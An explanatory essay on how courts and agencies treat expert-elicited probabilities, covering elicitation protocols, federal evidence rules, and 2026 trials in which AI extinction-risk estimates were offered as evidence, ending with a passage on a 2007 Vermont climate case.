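# Expert Probability Judgments as Evidence in Courts and Regulatory Proceedings

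## What an elicited probability is, and the legal tests it meets

An elicited probability is a number an expert gives, based on judgment, when asked how likely an event is. For example, an engineer may estimate that a dam has a one in 50,000 chance of failing in a given year without ever having seen a dam of that design fail. Risk analysts use such numbers when there is no record of past cases to count. Elicited probabilities have appeared in nuclear licensing, pollution rules, endangered-species decisions and a trade dispute over apples, and surveys now collect them from AI researchers on whether AI will cause human extinction. How far a judge or an agency may rely on one depends heavily on the forum.

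The word "probability" has two meanings here. When a car insurer says that 4% of its drivers crash in a year, that is a frequency. The engineer's figure for the dam is a subjective probability, meaning a degree of belief. O'Hagan's *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), a statistician's guide to collecting such judgments, traces the theory of subjective probability to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and later to Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. The usual way to give a degree of belief a definite meaning is a bet. If your probability of rain tomorrow is 20%, then 20 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. The theory requires a person's probabilities to be consistent with each other. Someone who sells the rain ticket for 20 cents and a no-rain ticket for 70 cents, for example, collects 90 cents and pays out a dollar whatever the weather.

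Consistency is a weak requirement, though, because two experts can both be perfectly consistent while one says 1% and the other says 60%. A judge would like to know whether an expert is well calibrated, meaning that events the expert calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. A one-off event can't show this, since its failure to happen is compatible with both 1% and 60%. Evidence that a number deserves trust therefore has to come from how the expert arrived at it or from the expert's record on questions with known answers.

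Experts don't avoid the problem by using words instead of numbers. O'Hagan asked people on a training course to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow. Some first gave a journey time they were 95% confident of beating, others a time they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups answered about 90 minutes on average. This was one small sample, but it suggests that phrases like "very likely" have little exact meaning even for the people who use them.

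### How an elicitation runs

O'Hagan describes one elicitation from start to finish. In July 2014, for a planning project that the UK Department of Health had commissioned, five experts spent a day estimating how many long-term conditions, such as diabetes and heart disease, people aged 85 and over would have in 2035. The steps were roughly these:

1. **Define the quantity.** The experts agree on a wording that nobody can read two ways.
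2. **Choose the experts.** O'Hagan recommends four to eight, and advises against inviting anyone who won't listen or who will defer to another member. The 2014 panel had a statistician, a public health director, an epidemiologist, a policy analyst and a health service officer.
3. **Brief them.** Everyone gets the same dossier of evidence, some training in probability and a practice question. In 2014 this took the whole morning, and the panel reached the real question at 14:15.
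4. **Ask for quantiles.** Each expert privately writes down a lowest and a highest plausible value, then a median (the true value is equally likely to lie above or below it), then the quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts.
5. **Probe for overconfidence.** The facilitator asks the experts to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside their range. An expert who would believe the report, and not suspect a mistake, has drawn the range too narrowly.
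6. **Combine.** The experts see each other's answers, argue about them, and settle on one distribution that a rational, impartial observer could hold.
7. **Document.** Standard forms record the evidence, the individual judgments and the reasons.

Experts give a range before a median to reduce anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a number already in mind. O'Hagan tested this effect on about 180 course participants, who gave probabilities that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and more than 2 million. Those who met the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities on both. Starting with a range puts an anchor at each end, and the two roughly cancel when the expert judges the median.

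Overconfidence is the better-known fault. In some studies, intervals that people called 95% certain contained the true value as little as 65% of the time. O'Hagan offers several explanations. Some put less blame on the experts, such as the possibility that researchers pick trivia questions because the answers are surprising. Another is that people find small probabilities, even 5%, hard to judge. This matters a lot for law because regulators often ask about probabilities as small as one in a million.

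The method used to combine experts' probabilities can change the result more than the evidence does. Suppose three experts put the chance of some event at 0.1%, 1% and 30%. The plain average is 10.4%, the median is 1%, and the geometric mean of the odds, another respectable method, gives 1.6%. O'Hagan cites a proof that no fixed pooling formula satisfies even two reasonable consistency conditions at once, and the leading protocols combine judgments differently. The Sheffield protocol, used in the 2014 workshop, relies on discussion. The Cooke protocol keeps the experts apart and gives more weight to those who score well on test questions. The Delphi protocol circulates anonymous answers among the group for two or more rounds and then averages them. Nobody has shown which is most accurate, since that would require randomly assigning many real experts to the protocols and asking them questions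 in their own field whose answers later become known.

O'Hagan also asks whose probability the combined figure is, which matters in practice because an average is not any one expert's belief. The Sheffield forms name the panel members but do not record who made which argument. This anonymity helps experts speak candidly, but it is awkward in court, where the opposing lawyer expects to question the person who holds the opinion.

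### Getting in, and counting for something once in

In a US trial, the judge decides whether evidence is admissible, meaning whether it may be considered at all. The factfinder, usually a jury, then decides how much weight to give it. An opponent who thinks an expert's 10% should be 1% can challenge the estimate at either stage, but getting it excluded helps the opponent much more. In a civil case, a party that loses its only expert on an essential point will often lose the case before a jury sits.

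Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs the admissibility of expert testimony. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in the scientific handbook for federal judges, sets out the version in force since 1 December 2023. If the other side objects, the party offering the expert must show the judge that, more likely than not, the witness has the right knowledge or experience, the testimony will help, it rests on sufficient facts or data, reliable methods produced it, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

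The "more likely than not" standard for admitting expert testimony applies to the reliability of the opinion, not to the probability it states. A judge may admit an expert's opinion that an event has a 2% chance of happening if the judge finds it more likely than not that the expert reached that figure by applying a sound method properly.

The 2023 amendment addressed two problems. First, many courts had treated a thin factual basis or a sloppy application of a method as a matter of weight for the jury. The rule-makers called this an error because the judge must decide those points first. Once the judge has decided them, remaining complaints, such as that the expert missed a study or two, go to weight. Second, some experts used a good method but claimed more than it could support. For example, a cell-phone analyst who can place a phone in a general area may not testify to its exact position.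 An elicited probability is open to the same objection when a witness presents a rough judgment as a measured rate.

The Supreme Court worked out what "reliable" means in three cases. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the plaintiffs blamed an anti-nausea drug for birth defects. The trial judge had excluded their experts under a 1923 test that required a method to be generally accepted among scientists. The Court made general acceptance one of five factors and told judges to act as gatekeepers. The Academies' chapter illustrates the factors with *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), where an appeals court admitted results from STRmix, a program that estimates whether a person contributed to a mixed DNA sample. An elicited probability fits these factors less easily than STRmix's results do.

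| Daubert factor | STRmix | An elicited probability of a one-off event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Researchers ran it on mixtures made in a laboratory | Nobody can rerun the event; a questioner can only test the expert on other questions |
| Peer review | Over 50 peer-reviewed articles | A large literature on methods, seldom a review of the particular number |
| Error rate | Correctly excluded non-contributors 99.1% of the time | Unknown for the number itself |
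| Standards | A national association of forensic laboratories has standards for such software | Written protocols exist, but an expert can ignore them |
| General acceptance | The FBI and many government laboratories use it | Common in risk analysis, with no agreement on the best protocol |

The error rate is the most serious of these problems, and running the elicitation workshop carefully doesn't fix it. But the Court described the factors as flexible and left judges free to use others, so failing to meet one factor doesn't decide the matter.

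*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) is probably the more dangerous precedent. The plaintiff's experts said that industrial chemicals called PCBs had promoted his lung cancer. They relied on infant mice that had developed a different cancer and on four studies of people, none of which supported the conclusion. The Court found too wide an "analytical gap" between the data and the opinion, which left only the expert's say-so (*ipse dixit*). A probability stated without reasons is almost pure say-so. Justice Stevens, dissenting on this point, objected that the majority had rejected the studies one at a time when the experts had weighed them together. Elicited probabilities nearly always depend on that sort of overall weighing, since no single study implies the number. The expert therefore needs to use the dossier and the written reasons to show the steps from the evidence to the probability.

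In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) the Court extended the judge's duty to experts who work from experience. A tire analyst had blamed a defect for a blowout, using his own four-part test to rule out other causes, but had discounted some of the test's results. The Court's standard was whether an expert shows in court "the same level of intellectual rigor" as in ordinary practice in the field. It doubted that the analyst would have reported his conclusion to his former employer, Michelin, on the same grounds. Comparing testimony with ordinary practice can also help a court assess an elicited probability, because some specialists state probabilities under a protocol as part of their normal work, while others first do so for litigation.

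A later case, *United States v. Valencia-Lopez* (2020), comes closest to an elicited probability. The defendant said that a drug cartel had forced him to carry its drugs, and a law enforcement expert testified that the likelihood of a cartel using a coerced courier was "almost nil." The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the trial judge should not have admitted this testimony, because nobody had shown how the witness's extensive experience could lead to such certainty.

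Other rulings protect experts from judges who just dislike their conclusions. In *Ruiz-Troche v. Pepsi Cola* (1998), a pharmacologist had estimated a dead driver's cocaine dose from the drug's half-life, which varies from person to person. The trial judge excluded the estimate because other pharmacologists used a different technique, and the appeals court reversed. An expert need not be right or use the best method to testify. This helps when the evidence is an elicited probability, because reasonable experts disagree about elicitation protocols. Appeals courts also defer to trial judges on reliability, so two judges could rule differently on the same probability and both be upheld. Some courts screen expert testimony less strictly when a judge sits without a jury, reasoning that the judge can discount weak evidence, although at least one federal appeals court has expressed doubt about that.

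### Other people's numbers, and alarming ones

Elicited probabilities often come from panels, and usually only one member, or an outside analyst, testifies. The absent members' numbers are then hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true. Federal courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies, mainly because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made the statement. One exception, which might cover a published elicitation, lets a lawyer read aloud from a publication that an expert has vouched for as a reliable authority.

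A more common way around this problem is Rule 703, which lets an expert rely on inadmissible facts or data if experts in the field would reasonably rely on that kind of material. In *Nicholson v. Biomet* (2022), for example, a biomedical engineer could draw on medical reports that were hearsay because engineers who design implants routinely do so. A seismologist could likewise draw on a panel of colleagues if seismologists ordinarily do.

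The expert must still form an opinion rather than just pass one along. In *Dura Automotive Systems v. CTS* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to let a groundwater expert vouch for computer models that colleagues had built and the expert lacked the skill to assess. The expert may rely on the inadmissible material, but the party that called the expert may reveal it to the jury only if its value in helping the jury evaluate the opinion substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect. A jury might therefore hear the witness's estimate of 5% without hearing that twelve other people gave the same estimate.

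Rule 403 applies to all evidence, including expert testimony. A judge may exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its probative value. Unfair prejudice means a tendency to lead jurors to decide on an improper basis, often an emotional one. In a close case, Rule 403 favors admission, unlike Rule 703, which favors keeping the material from the jury. A probability of mass death can provoke strong emotion, and jurors may give a precise-looking figure more weight than the judgment behind it deserves. The Court in *Daubert* noted that expert evidence can be both powerful and misleading, and that judges may therefore use Rule 403 to control experts more strictly than other witnesses.

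State courts have their own rules. In California, *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012) requires judges to exclude expert opinion that rests on speculation, on material no expert could reasonably use, or on reasoning that the expert's material does not support. Unlike the federal courts, California's courts never adopted *Daubert*'s factors, and they still require general acceptance for new scientific techniques.

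### The judges' handbook

The chapter on admissibility belongs to Kagan, Kaye and colleagues' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (2025), which the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, produces with the National Academies. It appeared on 31 December 2025, with new guides to eyewitness identification, computer science and AI. None of its guides takes expert elicitation as its subject. The nearest material is in the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (2025), which explains that Bayes' rule can give the probability that a hypothesis is true in light of data:

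P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data)

Bayes' rule requires P(hypothesis), the probability of the hypothesis before the data came in, and where no frequency supplies it, someone must estimate it by judgment. An earlier edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* described the Bayesian approach as one in which probabilities represent "subjective degrees of belief." A judge can learn from those pages that such probabilities exist, but not how to tell a good one from a bad one.

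According to Eos' *Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges* (2026), 27 Republican state attorneys general asked the Center in late January 2026 to remove the edition's guide to climate science, and on 6 February the Center's director replied that it had been removed. The Academies kept the guide on their own website until August, then took it down for an independent review. The National Academy of Sciences' *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) describes this as a review of the process, not of climate science. Pielke (2026), in *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies*, alleges that more than 40% of the guide's text on extreme weather came from an article whose lead author is counsel to a firm suing fossil fuel companies. The guide's authors say that outside scientists and judges reviewed it as strictly as every other chapter.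 The dispute does not involve the admissibility chapter. But the climate guide covered projections of future harm, so it was the most likely place for a judge to read about forecasts that rely on expert assessment, and the version most judges use no longer includes it.

### Agencies

Federal agencies work under much looser rules of evidence than courts do, partly because they have no jury to protect. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 allows an agency in a formal hearing to receive any oral or documentary evidence, including hearsay, and requires it to exclude only what is irrelevant, immaterial or unduly repetitious. Agencies usually write general rules without such a hearing. They publish a proposal, take written comments from anyone, and answer the significant ones. An elicited probability that would never reach a jury can therefore be part of the rulemaking record from the start.

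*Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) shows how wide the difference is. At a hearing on disability benefits, a labour-market expert testified that the country had 240,000 bench-assembler jobs and 120,000 sorter jobs that the applicant could do. The expert said the figures came partly from private surveys but declined to hand over the surveys. The Supreme Court held that this refusal did not automatically disqualify the testimony as "substantial evidence," the fairly low standard that courts apply to findings from formal hearings. In a jury trial, the same testimony would have been open to exclusion under *Joiner*. Agencies' looser rules still impose limits, however, and some appeals courts have said that junk science has no more place in an agency than in a court.

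The harder test comes when someone sues. For most rules, the court asks whether the agency's action was "arbitrary" or "capricious." The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), in which the government had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. The Supreme Court said that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts it found connect to its choice. An agency fails the test if it ignores an important aspect of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. The Court ruled against the government, which had given no reason for not simply requiring airbags.

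Judges applying this test don't ask whether they would have picked the same number. The Supreme Court said in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983) that judges are most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. In that case, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would release nothing harmful, while admitting that this was uncertain, and the Court let the assumption stand. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Court accepted a prediction about media ownership that the Federal Communications Commission had made from sparse data, because no one had given the agency better data. A lack of frequency data is therefore much less of an obstacle under this test than under Rule 702.

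An agency must explain its reasoning when it makes a decision. The court reviews the record the agency had at the time, and since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) it has judged the decision on the reasons the agency gave then, so government lawyers cannot add better ones later. An agency that relies on a panel's combined estimate of 3% should expect to defend its choice of panel, its method of combining the answers, and its treatment of an expert who said 30%. If the explanation falls short, the court will usually send the matter back, and the agency may then repeat the elicitation and explain it adequately.

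## Two 2026 trials in which AI extinction risk was offered as evidence

In 2026 two juries in the San Francisco Bay Area heard expert testimony from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. In Oakland he testified for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI. In San Francisco he testified for a protester who had sat in front of OpenAI's chained front door. The Oakland judge explained in writing what Russell could tell the jury about human extinction and why, while the record of the San Francisco case is much thinner.

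### Musk v. Altman: four opinions, three admitted

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, arguing that they had turned a charity into a business for their own gain. He also sued Microsoft, a major investor, for helping them. His claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment went to trial. Musk wanted the defendants to give the nonprofit as much as $150 billion, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

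Neither claim requires a jury to decide how dangerous AI is. Russell's role was to provide background. Musk argued that the founders had chosen a charity because they thought AI was too important and too risky to leave to companies chasing profit. Russell could explain why a sensible person might think so.

OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to exclude Russell entirely. Its motion called him a "prominent AI doomer" with "alarmist" views, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. The Midas Project, an advocacy group that has criticized OpenAI, pointed out that Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Altman's signature was embarrassing for OpenAI, but it did little to support any particular probability, because the statement doesn't give one.

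Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 25 March in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). She found Russell qualified, noting that he had studied AI for nearly fifty years, and then went through his four opinions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at almost everything they do.

| Russell's opinion | OpenAI's objection | Ruling |
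| --- | --- | --- |
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Irrelevant and unfairly prejudicial | Admitted |
| Without investment and progress in understanding and controlling AI, it carries substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and systemic effects | Irrelevant and unfairly prejudicial | Admitted |
| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the safety risks | Rests on Russell's say-so and an anonymous news article | Admitted |
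| If nobody adequately addresses the risks, they could become catastrophic | Speculative, unreliable, and built on other people's extinction probabilities | Excluded |

OpenAI argued that Russell's testimony was irrelevant because he had no opinion about OpenAI's own safety practices. Gonzalez Rogers held that he didn't need one to help the jury decide whether the company had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. She also saw no unfair prejudice, because Musk had started a for-profit AI company himself. Russell's opinion on incentives faced the *Joiner* objection that it rested only on the expert's word. She rejected that objection because long experience in a field can support that kind of opinion, and because Russell had also cited the huge private investments in AI.

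The opinion on catastrophe failed for two reasons. Russell's report cited probabilities that AGI would cause human extinction, but Musk's lawyers had confirmed at a hearing on 13 March that Russell did not adopt them as his own. The judge wrote that an expert cannot be "a conduit or transmitter for testimonial hearsay." The people who had made the estimates would not testify, and OpenAI could not have found out how they reached them by cross-examining Russell.

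Her other reason was Rule 403. She found that, to the extent that the opinion relied on "unsupported assertions" of such probabilities, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value as evidence. OpenAI's lawyer had argued at the March hearing that jurors might start worrying about themselves and their families, according to Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site.

The conduit rule doesn't quite fit here. Gonzalez Rogers took the wording from *United States v. Shih* (2023), a criminal case about exporting semiconductor chips to China. "Testimonial" is a term from the constitutional right of criminal defendants to confront the witnesses against them. A civil defendant like OpenAI has no such right, and a lab executive guessing at the odds of extinction in an interview isn't giving testimony in that sense. The result was probably still correct. Rule 703 lets an expert in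 a civil case use hearsay to form an opinion, but Russell offered no opinion about the percentages for the hearsay to support.

In the same order, the judge treated other evidence the same way. She admitted testimony from Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former OpenAI board members, about an article they had written for *The Economist*. She excluded testimony quoting a *Wall Street Journal* article because its author was not a witness. She also excluded papers from the California and Delaware attorneys general about OpenAI's restructuring, partly because nobody from either office would be available for cross-examination. An AI researcher who testified to defend a personal estimate would therefore have answered the hearsay objection, but not the objections under Rules 702 and 403. Altman was a party, so his own past remarks are not hearsay when the other side offers them. That rule does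 not cover the heads of rival labs or survey respondents, who were not parties.

Gonzalez Rogers did not decide whether any extinction probability could pass Rule 702. OpenAI had argued that Russell's was unreliable, but a judge can more easily avoid that question when a number's own sponsor won't adopt it. Her ruling doesn't bind other judges, who could read it as a decision about one badly sponsored set of numbers.

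### Where the percentages came from

Russell's answers to lawyers under oath on 2 December 2025 gave OpenAI good material for its attack. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes part of the transcript. Asked whether there was any "scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on AGI extinction risk," Russell called it the right question and said he couldn't tell where the widely quoted estimates came from. He said of the economist Daron Acemoglu's 25% estimate, "I don't know where he gets that from," beyond its being Acemoglu's best guess. Russell put the estimates of several AI scientists and company heads in the same range. Asked again, he said such a percentage was very difficult to give, partly because nobody understands how these systems work, and that the evidence so far was qualitative.

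This is a candid answer, and it would have been very awkward for any witness who then tried to give the jury a percentage.

Russell did, however, make better use of the estimates than just repeating them, by comparing them with the risk people would accept. He put that at about 1 in 100 million per year, comparable with the background risk of extinction from asteroids, and said that nothing the experts say suggests AI is anywhere near that safe. His conclusion would hold even if the experts were greatly overstating the risk. An annual risk of 1% is a million times higher than his acceptable level, so if they were overstating it by a factor of 10,000, it would still be 100 times too high.

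But the argument fails if the estimates could be wrong by any amount. If nobody has a reliable way to produce the numbers, nobody can say that they are wrong by less than a factor of a million. To repair the argument, Russell would have needed to offer a lower bound of his own, such as a risk of at least 1 in 10,000 a year, and give reasons for it. That is a much weaker claim than 25%, and he could have defended it under cross-examination. Musk's lawyers instead used the industry leaders' estimates to support the view that some risk existed, without putting a figure on it.

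Local News Matters has a different version of whose number it was. At the March hearing, OpenAI's lawyer told the judge that Russell had determined a risk of 1 to 3 percent each year over a ten-year period. If the annual risk is constant, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is one minus the chance of getting through all ten:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26.3%

The total at the top of the range is below 30% because each later year's risk only matters if the catastrophe hasn't already happened.

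This conflicts with the order, in which the judge records that Russell did not adopt the probabilities he cited. The yearly figures were most likely converted from the industry's estimates, since a 10 to 25 percent chance of extinction within a decade works out to roughly 1 to 3 percent a year. If so, the lawyer was attributing to Russell a calculation based on other people's guesses. Expressing a guess as an annual rate makes it look more like an actuary's figure but adds no evidence. The questions those people were asked, and the periods they covered, vary a lot across surveys and interviews.

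### The estimate the judge let in

In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers much more readily admitted another expert's percentage based on judgment. C. Paul Wazzan, Musk's damages expert, had estimated that Musk's contributions accounted for 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value. This is a share of value, not a probability, but it raises similar problems. There are no records of otherwise identical startups with and without Musk to compare, and nobody can calculate an error rate. OpenAI argued that there was no science behind the method.

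Wazzan gave four grounds for the range:

- Musk's share of the money that OpenAI received before he left in 2018
- the stake proposed for him in a table of possible shareholdings that the founders drew up in 2017
- his current stake in xAI, the AI company he started later
- his contributions other than money

The judge wrote that she had to decide whether Wazzan's method was unreliable or lacked sufficient facts, not whether she agreed with him. She found that he had explained why each factor mattered and how the factors led to his range. She answered the complaint that he used no accepted method by writing that startups are unusual things to value and that the facts of the dispute were fairly novel. She treated the complaint that he had cherry-picked factors as a question of how much weight his testimony deserved, not whether to admit it. She had been more worried at the March hearing, where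 she pressed Musk's lawyers to explain what qualified Wazzan to value a startup in this industry. According to Local News Matters, she seemed satisfied when she heard that he was also a venture capitalist who had funded a number of companies over ten years.

Was it fair to let in 50 to 75 percent and keep out the extinction figures? Mostly yes. The simplest test is to swap the experts' positions. Suppose Wazzan had written that three investors put Musk's share at 50 to 75 percent, that he didn't know how they got there, and that he wasn't adopting their view. The judge would almost certainly have excluded that too. Wazzan had an estimate of his own and reasons that OpenAI's lawyers could attack one by one. They could ask, for example, what Musk's stake in a different company, founded years later, has to do with the value of OpenAI. (It's a good question.)

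Wazzan's estimate was also more relevant to the case, because if the jury found for Musk, someone would have to decide how much of the defendants' gain to take away. No issue in the case depended on whether the chance of extinction was 1% or 25%. The judge also couldn't make jurors forget hearing of a one in four chance that their children would die, but she could correct a mistake about money. When OpenAI complained that Wazzan's method might count the same gains twice, she replied that she could sort that out after the trial.

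The treatment of novelty is harder to defend. Gonzalez Rogers excused Wazzan from using an accepted method partly because his problem was new, and AI extinction is newer still. She was also willing to accept Russell's experience as the basis for his opinion on incentives. Her summary of Wazzan's report gives no formula for deriving 50 to 75 percent from his four factors, and a rival expert with the same factors might well have said 30 percent. She accepted an expert's own judgment supported by a list of reasons, at least on a question about money, so the order doesn't show that courts want measured quantities.

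Her ruling on the catastrophe opinion was also broader than her reasons for it. Russell's summary of the opinion contained no number, only the claim that unaddressed risks could become catastrophic. Both of the judge's objections concerned the probabilities he cited in support. Musk's lawyers noticed that she had nevertheless excluded the whole opinion.

### What the jury heard

On Thursday 30 April, before the jury came in, OpenAI objected to a slide that Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, had prepared for Russell's testimony. The slide mentioned the risk of a catastrophic event. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, Molo replied that the judge had only barred testimony quantifying the likelihood of extinction, and that Russell could still refer to the risk.

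Gonzalez Rogers rejected that reading, though it was a fair one given the order's reasoning, and said that Russell could not discuss catastrophe or extinction at all. Molo said it was ironic for a company that claims to care about AI safety to keep the subject from the jury. He told the judge, "This is a real risk, we all could die," in the version reported by TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die*. She said she believed that he believed it, and that his own client was creating a company in the same field despite these risks. According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), she also said that Russell could testify to the risks she had found credible.

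The reason she gave that day was different from the ones in her order. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, and she would not let the lawyers get sidetracked. She added that a federal court might one day hold such a trial. On that reasoning, the quality of the probability estimate hardly matters. Even if Russell had run a full Sheffield workshop, with eight experts and a day of training, and adopted the result as his own opinion, she could still have excluded it because the jury didn't need it to decide the case.

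Jurors heard about extinction anyway, because Musk had testified earlier in the trial that he worried AI "could also kill everyone" and therefore wanted a counterweight to Google. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* describes him as having skirted the judge's guidance. But Musk's reasons for founding OpenAI were part of the case, and a witness can explain what he feared without proving that the fear was correct. The rules for experts did not apply to him, because he was describing his own motives.

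Russell testified the following Monday, 4 May, at $5,000 an hour. SecurityWeek reports that he listed dangers including discrimination, job losses, misinformation, and psychosis in chatbot users who become emotionally attached. He also told the jury that whichever company developed AGI first would have a very big advantage, and that the winner-take-all struggle was itself a threat to humanity, which came fairly close to the forbidden subject. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* notes that he was not there to assess OpenAI's internal safety policies. His testimony could therefore address why a race to AGI is dangerous, but not whether OpenAI had broken its promises by joining one.

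None of it decided the case, not even Wazzan's estimate, which had survived every objection. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge dismissed the suit after its finding, according to PBS News Hour's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The evidence about timing included a September 2020 post by Musk, quoted in Piedmont Exedra: "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft." Microsoft argued that he'd had three years to sue it and had taken more than four.

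### People v. Kaufmyn and the necessity defense

The San Francisco trial came closer to making extinction risk the issue. Wynd Kaufmyn, 68, is an organizer with Stop AI, a protest group that wants a permanent international ban on developing AI. On 22 February 2025, members of the group chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices, and Kaufmyn and others sat in front of it. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* reports that police told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, and that they refused.

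Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, a defense that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. Kaufmyn said before the trial that her side had also subpoenaed Altman but that the subpoena had failed in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). At that point the judge had not yet agreed to allow the necessity defense.

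In California, a defendant who claims necessity must prove that the defense more likely than not applies. Under the state's pattern jury instruction, she must show that she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, had no adequate legal alternative, and did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided. She must also show that she reasonably believed the act was necessary and that she did not substantially contribute to the emergency. A judge has to give this instruction only if substantial evidence supports the defense.

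The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four misdemeanor counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse. Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the count of interfering with a business on First Amendment grounds, Mishaan told Gazetteer SF for *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, and she expected to serve seven. She said the verdict surprised her, given Russell's testimony.

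Neither the District Attorney's release nor Gazetteer SF's coverage mentions whether Begert gave the jury the necessity instruction or whether Russell stated a probability. Russell's presence suggests that Begert let some version of the defense reach at least the evidence stage, since it's hard to see what else an AI expert could contribute to a trespassing case. But a judge can hear the evidence and then decline to give the instruction. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end. That is her interpretation, since jurors in a criminal trial return a verdict without giving reasons. They may have thought the extinction risk negligible, or thought it serious and convicted anyway.

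If the necessity defense did reach the jury, the emergency requirement was probably the biggest obstacle, because California courts look for harm in the immediate future. The highest figure from the Oakland hearing was 3% a year, which, spread evenly, is about a 1 in 12,000 chance of catastrophe on any given day. Kaufmyn's best reply would be that the dangerous decisions are being made now, and that nobody will be able to stop the harm once it is imminent.

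Climate protesters make the same argument, and courts have split on it. In *State v. Ward* (2019), a Washington appeals court held that a man who had shut a valve on an oil pipeline should have been allowed to present a necessity defense to the jury. But in *United States v. Schoon* (1991), which involved defendants who had disrupted a tax office to protest American policy in El Salvador, the federal appeals court that covers California held that necessity is never available to people who break a law other than the one they object to. That rule would exclude Kaufmyn, who was not protesting trespass law. *Schoon* doesn't bind California's state courts, but much of its reasoning carries over, particularly the point that protesters can always lobby the legislature. Kaufmyn weakened her position on this point after the verdict, when she told Gazetteer SF that her group would turn to City Hall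 because the legislators there are "the ones that need to stop those companies."

Other people's extinction estimates would have been easier to admit as evidence in Kaufmyn's trial than in Musk's. Her beliefs, and whether they were reasonable, are elements of the defense, and evidence of what she had read or heard isn't hearsay if offered only to show why she believed it. She had cited Altman's remark that the worst case for AI is "lights out for all of us." The California Supreme Court also held in *People v. Sanchez* (2016) that experts may relay general background knowledge from their field, but not hearsay about the particular events of the case. A survey of AI researchers could plausibly count as background. This evidence helps show that Kaufmyn's fear was reasonable, but she would also have had to persuade the jury that someone standing a few feet from a public sidewalk could reasonably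 believe that chaining a door would make people safer, which the evidence doesn't show.

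## Climate forecasts in a Vermont courtroom and in EPA's endangerment finding

In 2007, a climate scientist predicted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont that rising seas would cover the entire East Coast. The lawsuit concerned California's limits on greenhouse gas emissions from new vehicles, which Vermont had adopted in 2005. General Motors, DaimlerChrysler, two trade associations and three dealers argued that federal fuel-economy law prevented the state from doing so. Judge William Sessions tried the case, *Green Mountain Chrysler Plymouth Dodge Jeep v. Crombie*, without a jury over sixteen days in April and May. He devoted nearly twenty pages of his ruling to whether he could consider the forecast at all.

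The scientist was James Hansen, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies and testified for the state. He expected two to three degrees Celsius of warming if emissions kept growing at their current rate, which would take the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica past a "tipping point," after which they would break up quickly with little or no further push. His evidence came mostly from the distant past. About 3.5 million years ago, the planet was two to three degrees warmer and the sea was 25 meters higher. At the end of the last ice age, the sea rose 20 meters in 400 years, or a meter every two decades. Recent satellite data also showed Greenland losing ice, and earthquakes there had doubled in frequency twice since 1993.

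Hansen did not give a percentage for any of these forecasts. According to Sessions, he called a large sea-level rise "virtually certain" if emissions kept increasing, and conceded that no model could predict its size or timing. The carmakers asked the judge to exclude the tipping-point and ice-sheet testimony as "pure speculation," but they did not challenge his forecast that the same warming would wipe out a significant fraction of the world's species.

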